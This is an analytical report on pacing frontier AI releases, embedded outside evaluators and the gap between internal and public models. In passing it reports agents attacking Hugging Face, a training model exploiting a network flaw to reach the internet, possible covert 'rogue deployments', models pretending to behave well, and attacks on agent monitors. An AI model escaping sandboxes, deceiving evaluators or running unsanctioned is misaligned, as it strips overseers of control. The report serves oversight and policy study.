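The author says the largest downside of release is plausibly that it helps rivals. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Both would speed up AI development and shrink the leader's advantage, leaving the leader less time to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. Nobody has shown how well such blocks work,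 and a developer can't easily tell a rival's engineer from any other programmer.

The post's author published it with less editing than usual and expected that their view might change. Much of the case for early release rests on the danger of takeover, so readers who think takeover is unlikely will find the case less urgent. The point about public understanding doesn't depend on that danger.

Slow adoption also weakens the case for early release. Early release quickly shows millions of people what a model can say and do in a conversation, but it does not make a hospital finish its security review any sooner. The developer would still have to wait for customers to integrate the model deeply before finding the failures that appear only then, and in the meantime its rivals would already have the model. The author's recommendation is therefore better suited to informing the public than to discovering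 how agents fail in companies.

The author also worries that laws can accidentally widen the gap. California requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and New York will do the same from 2027, so a developer can put off part of the work by keeping a model in-house. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Amodei called for risk assessment rules that also cover models used internally. Such rules would remove much of the incentive to keep models in-house.

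METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, had already questioned whether release should be the main safety checkpoint. Crash tests before sale suit cars because cars mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. Once a model is trained, a company can withdraw it from customers or staff at once, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps it.

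In a 2025 report on internal deployment, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, expected companies to use their most advanced systems in-house first and found almost no governance of that stage.

METR proposed a different remedy from the AI Futures Project's. It asked developers to forecast abilities earlier, test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, monitor internal agents, and tell the public how they manage the risk. None of these measures requires a company to release models earlier. METR still considered testing before release necessary, and accepted that keeping a model's abilities secret for a while can improve safety.

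The evidence for METR's third danger has grown since. In 2026, METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and METR did not claim that a rogue deployment had happened.

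### Evaluators inside the company

If an AI company keeps its strongest models internal, researchers from other organisations can still test them by working within the company as embedded evaluators, ideally with the same access as employees.

Outsiders had narrower access at first. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key Anthropic staff. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

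After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

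On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the fullest access so far. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic set four conditions for outside evaluators. They need the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to behave well, as well as independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

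| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR researchers | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company computers, office space, and internal systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Depends on the task, and can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, outside the excluded topics | Apollo and Transluce may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
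| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

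Four organisations are working with OpenAI. Apollo is spending four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The pilot falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that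 it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Mother Jones was harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is generous to the company, because it chose its examiners and could presumably stop inviting them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Earlier investigators had six days at OpenAI, which led them to rely on unreliable AI help.

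Even so, access has given the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR could read a private version of the report. That version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

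METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from the embedded team's work, let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish defended the heavy redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The embedded team has stronger publication rights, but their value will depend on what Anthropic counts as a narrow redaction.

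The ban on customer data matters most for iterative deployment. It protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. It also means the embedded researchers can study what an unreleased model does on Anthropic's own systems, but not what a released model does in an insurer's claims department.

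## What the gap implies for the pace of release

Embedded evaluators can study a model on its developer's systems, but their studies cannot replace the months of use it has not yet had at insurers and payroll offices. A developer that wants lessons from that use in time for its next model has to release models more slowly, get customers to use them sooner, or find other evidence. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their development and asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

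### Longer intervals between releases

A longer interval between releases directly lengthens the feedback window. In the earlier example, with 13 weeks between releases and eight weeks to notice, understand and fix a failure, a fault that occurs once in 50,000 tasks had a 22% chance of appearing in time. Adding six weeks to the interval would raise that chance to 70%, because the extra weeks come when use is heaviest.

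After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle had become too fast and that the industry could skip a version. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up. The exception was needed because a developer that waits alone can lose customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, though OpenAI's upgrades may have met the exception by then.

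Longer intervals between releases help less if the laboratory keeps working at the same speed, because the next model differs more from the one customers have used and fewer lessons carry over. In Tewari's model of corporate investment, a much better successor also gives firms more reason to wait, so a longer interval could reduce deep use of the current AI model.

### Access that widens with use

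A developer can also open a model to a few customers and admit more once it has seen the model do enough work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: training and testing in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and wider release. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review. Reviewers can consider how much use they have observed. A stricter rule would require a fixed amount, so the wait would be longer when adoption is slower.

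Suppose a developer wants to see 150,000 payroll jobs without a serious failure, enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000. The table compares waiting for that many jobs with widening access after 13 weeks. The middle row uses the earlier growth rate, in which customers' weekly tasks rise by 1,000 each week.

| Weekly growth in use | Jobs after 13 weeks | Chance that a 1-in-50,000 fault has appeared | Time to reach 150,000 jobs |
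|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42,250 | 57% | 24 to 25 weeks |
| 1,000 | 84,500 | 82% | 17 weeks |
| 2,000 | 169,000 | 97% | 12 weeks |

With a fixed date, slow adoption reduces the evidence. With a fixed amount of use, it postpones wider access instead.

The requirement can't be too high at the start. The 50 partners in the earlier example, with 30 payroll jobs each a week, would take about two years to reach 150,000. But they need only two weeks to run 3,000, enough to rule out a fault in 1 job in 1,000. The developer could then admit 500 companies, which would run 30,000 jobs in two weeks, enough to rule out a fault in 1 job in 10,000. After that, 5,000 companies would run 150,000 jobs in one more week. If the fault did affect 1 job in 1,000, the first partners would encounter about three cases. Opening the model to all 5,000 companies at once would produce about 150 cases in the first week.

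This schedule is optimistic because it assumes that companies are ready to connect the model as soon as the developer admits them. It also leaves no time to investigate. The developer must count only relevant jobs whose results somebody checks. Otherwise, millions of answered homework questions would qualify a model to run payroll. The schedule needs a minimum duration too, because harm that takes 20 weeks to develop cannot appear in five weeks.

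### Faster adoption and longer access to old models

Developers can try to speed up deep use instead, as OpenAI has done by starting to help companies implement AI. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that Altman expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4's release in 2023 than he saw. An engineer who connects an agent to an insurer's claims database shortens the adoption lag and can see what happens to each claim afterwards, which the developer's logs do not record.

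In the 13-week example, though, doubling the growth in use helps much less than six extra weeks would. Faster adoption also exposes more people to a fault before anyone finds it. Implementation work is expensive and will probably go mainly to large companies, so it would add little evidence about the builder with twelve employees. OpenAI profits from deeper use whether or not that use makes the next model safer.

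Keeping older models available gives slow adopters more time to use the models they approve. A company that took four months to approve GPT-5.5, for example, would have had less than two months to use it in ChatGPT. If the model had stayed available longer, staff could have tested late reports of failures on both the old model and its successor to see whether the two models shared a weakness.

The new model gets less exposure as a result. If half of the customers stay with the old one, the new model's chance of showing the fault in time falls from 22% to 12%. The developer also has to pay for the computing power to run the old model and keep it secure. Offering the old model only through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or only to researchers would limit these drawbacks.

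### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI has slowed its development several times since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it suspended reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Besides the attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability.

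On 20 September a model in training exploited a network flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

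OpenAI's November account describes a more regular procedure. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that this slows its releases.

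Part of that evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step. OpenAI prepares one before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. Altman said that earlier safety frameworks focused on the release of finished models, while the new approach also examines models still in development.

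Staff have to write a safety case for a training run before anyone has used the resulting model, so any evidence from real use must come from its predecessors. They can test directly whether the model can leave its sandbox, so they need little evidence from use on that point. They need much more of it to argue that an agent will behave well in an insurer's claims department, and they will have little if few insurers used the previous agent.

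IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits the harm once somebody notices a problem, which took OpenAI up to 54 days in the Medicare case.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asks what developers would do with extra time. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought there was no good answer, because models were too weak to display the dangers worth studying. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

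The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei would use a slower pace for: better operations, work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more time for testing. Laboratories can do most of this without waiting for customers. Slow adoption therefore does little to weaken his case for slower development, but slower development does not guarantee the learning that iterative deployment needs.

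In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, pacing the frontier would include blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

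Anthropic has already delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. The reassigned staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

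The company also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety work but not for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal.

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can continue with the old model. If the wait ends before they finish the successor:

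*added delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)*

The two speeds describe how fast the company does research with the old model and with the new one.

| Research with the new model | Delay from 14 days | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

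The rule has the most effect when a new model would speed up research the most, as Amodei intends. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. With more ordinary improvements, a 14-day wait would lengthen the feedback window by only a day or two.

### What each wait could reveal

How much anyone can learn during a wait depends on its length. The next table gives the chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 50,000 tasks. It assumes that customers start using a model on the first day and increase their use at the earlier rate of 1,000 extra tasks a week, and it doesn't include time to fix the fault.

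| Wait | Customers' tasks | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2,000 | 4% |
| Six weeks | 18,000 | 30% |
| 60 days | About 37,000 | 52% |
| 90 days | About 83,000 | 81% |

Developers would learn less from customers during real waits. None of Anthropic's measures requires the company to release a model during the wait, and most firms need time before they can use a model for serious work. If every firm took 60 days to approve and connect the model, a 90-day wait would leave only 30 days of use, with a 17% chance of seeing the fault. A bank whose security review takes three months would contribute almost nothing.

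Fourteen days is more useful in a laboratory. In the earlier invented example, staff gave a new model 100,000 coding jobs a week. If the rule allowed a quarter of those jobs, such as those for safety research, the model would complete 50,000 in two weeks, and staff would have a 63% chance of seeing the coding fault. They could also replay old conversations and run automated tests.

Outside investigators usually need longer. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. A study that long would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Apollo's four-month study at OpenAI would fit into neither, but evaluators who already work inside a company could move faster.

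### Capability limits that all developers share

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

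They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

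OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a single number that rises or falls smoothly, but companies would need to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training. It is also a poor guide to many of the failures that matter here. A developer can train two agents from the same base model and give one far more practice at pursuing goals. If the limit applies to the base model's score, both agents count as equally capable, even if only one tends to exceed its permissions.

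Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might eventually check compliance.

A capability limit would keep a faulty model from becoming much more dangerous while people study it. It would also give customers time to catch up, though they might not use that time. A developer could meet the safeguards requirement with laboratory tests alone while companies still used its last model only to write letters.

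### How the remedies compare

For each remedy, the table lists the step of the feedback loop it mainly repairs and, in the last column, its likely effect on the gap between internal and public models.

| Remedy | Step repaired | Main cost | Who backs it or comes closest | Internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer release intervals | Use and correction | Lost sales and larger jumps between models | Mowshowitz | Wider, unless development slows too |
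| Access that widens with observed use | Release and use | Long waits where adoption is slow | OpenAI, through stage reviews | Wider until access opens |
| Help with adoption | Use and noticing | More people exposed to faults | OpenAI, through implementation work | Little change |
| Older models kept available | Noticing and correction | Computing power, and fewer users for new models | OpenAI, partly through its API | Little change |
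| Slower development | Correction | A smaller lead over rivals | Altman and Amodei | Smaller, if releases continue |
| Wait before a new model helps build another | Correction | Slower research | Amodei | Slower growth |
| Shared capability limits | Release and correction | Delayed benefits and the need for a checker | Altman, Brockman and Pachocki | Smaller, if limits cover internal models |

Most of the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2026 give laboratories more time to study and correct models. They do much less to produce evidence from deep use by customers. That would require longer intervals between releases, help with adoption, or access that depends on observed use. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker. Both companies continued to release new models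 in the autumn.

### Rivals and open-weight models

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. It wrote that if responsible developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Yet by November it had delayed a model on its own.

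Not all of its competitors have followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and Chinese laboratories published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

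The longer and more often a developer waits, the more ground it loses to competitors. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. If a law imposed 90-day waits and each new model doubled the speed of research, the added delay would be 45 days per generation. Four generations would use up a six-month lead if Chinese laboratories did not slow down. With a 20% improvement per model, it would take twelve generations. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Amodei wants to protect it with tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models.

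The objection has less force for learning from deployment. A developer's findings about its own model remain useful when a rival releases another one, and the developer can share them. But when customers switch to the rival's model, the first developer no longer learns from their use. If they switch to an open-weight model that they run privately, no developer sees the results.

### Checking that a pause is real

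Outsiders can easily verify a public release date, but they can't see most of the measures of 2026. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run begin. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed for its stock market listing on 26 October. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

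The 14-day wait is harder to check, because safety research is exempt and the company draws the line between safety and capability work. A study of how to monitor agents, for instance, might also reveal how to make them more persistent. An evaluator would need records of which jobs used the new model and why. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to keep or inspect such records.

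Amodei proposed embedded evaluators largely for this reason, and calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. METR's staff at Anthropic can probably see enough to check a training date or a sample of research jobs. But they could not directly check whether a model had completed 150,000 payroll jobs, because their access excludes customer data. Anthropic could give them anonymous counts and a way to test how it produced them.

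Mowshowitz doubts that inspection is enough without penalties. He worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Amodei's proposed law would partly address his concerns by letting regulators block a model's release, training or internal use. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that everything would then depend on the regulator, and that costly rules could protect the largest laboratories from competition.

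### When a pause hides progress

Delaying public release may not slow research inside the company. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's September proposal but expected research to continue at much the same speed while companies withheld new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, customers would have more time to use the old model, but what companies learned from that use would apply less and less to the models they were developing.

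Anthropic's measures only partly avoid this. The hold on general releases widens the gap, while the delays to training and internal use, including the 14-day rule, slow its growth. The AI Futures Project says a company should delay release only if it also slows internal use. That condition suggests a simple test for any pause, whether the strongest model staff use is moving further ahead of the strongest one customers can buy.

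Customers gain no experience with a withheld model, even when the pause passes this test. Anthropic has reason to keep a model from the public while its misuse classifiers are inadequate, but it could still give access to more vetted companies that want help with payroll or insurance claims. Otherwise, it would learn mostly about software and security during the pause.
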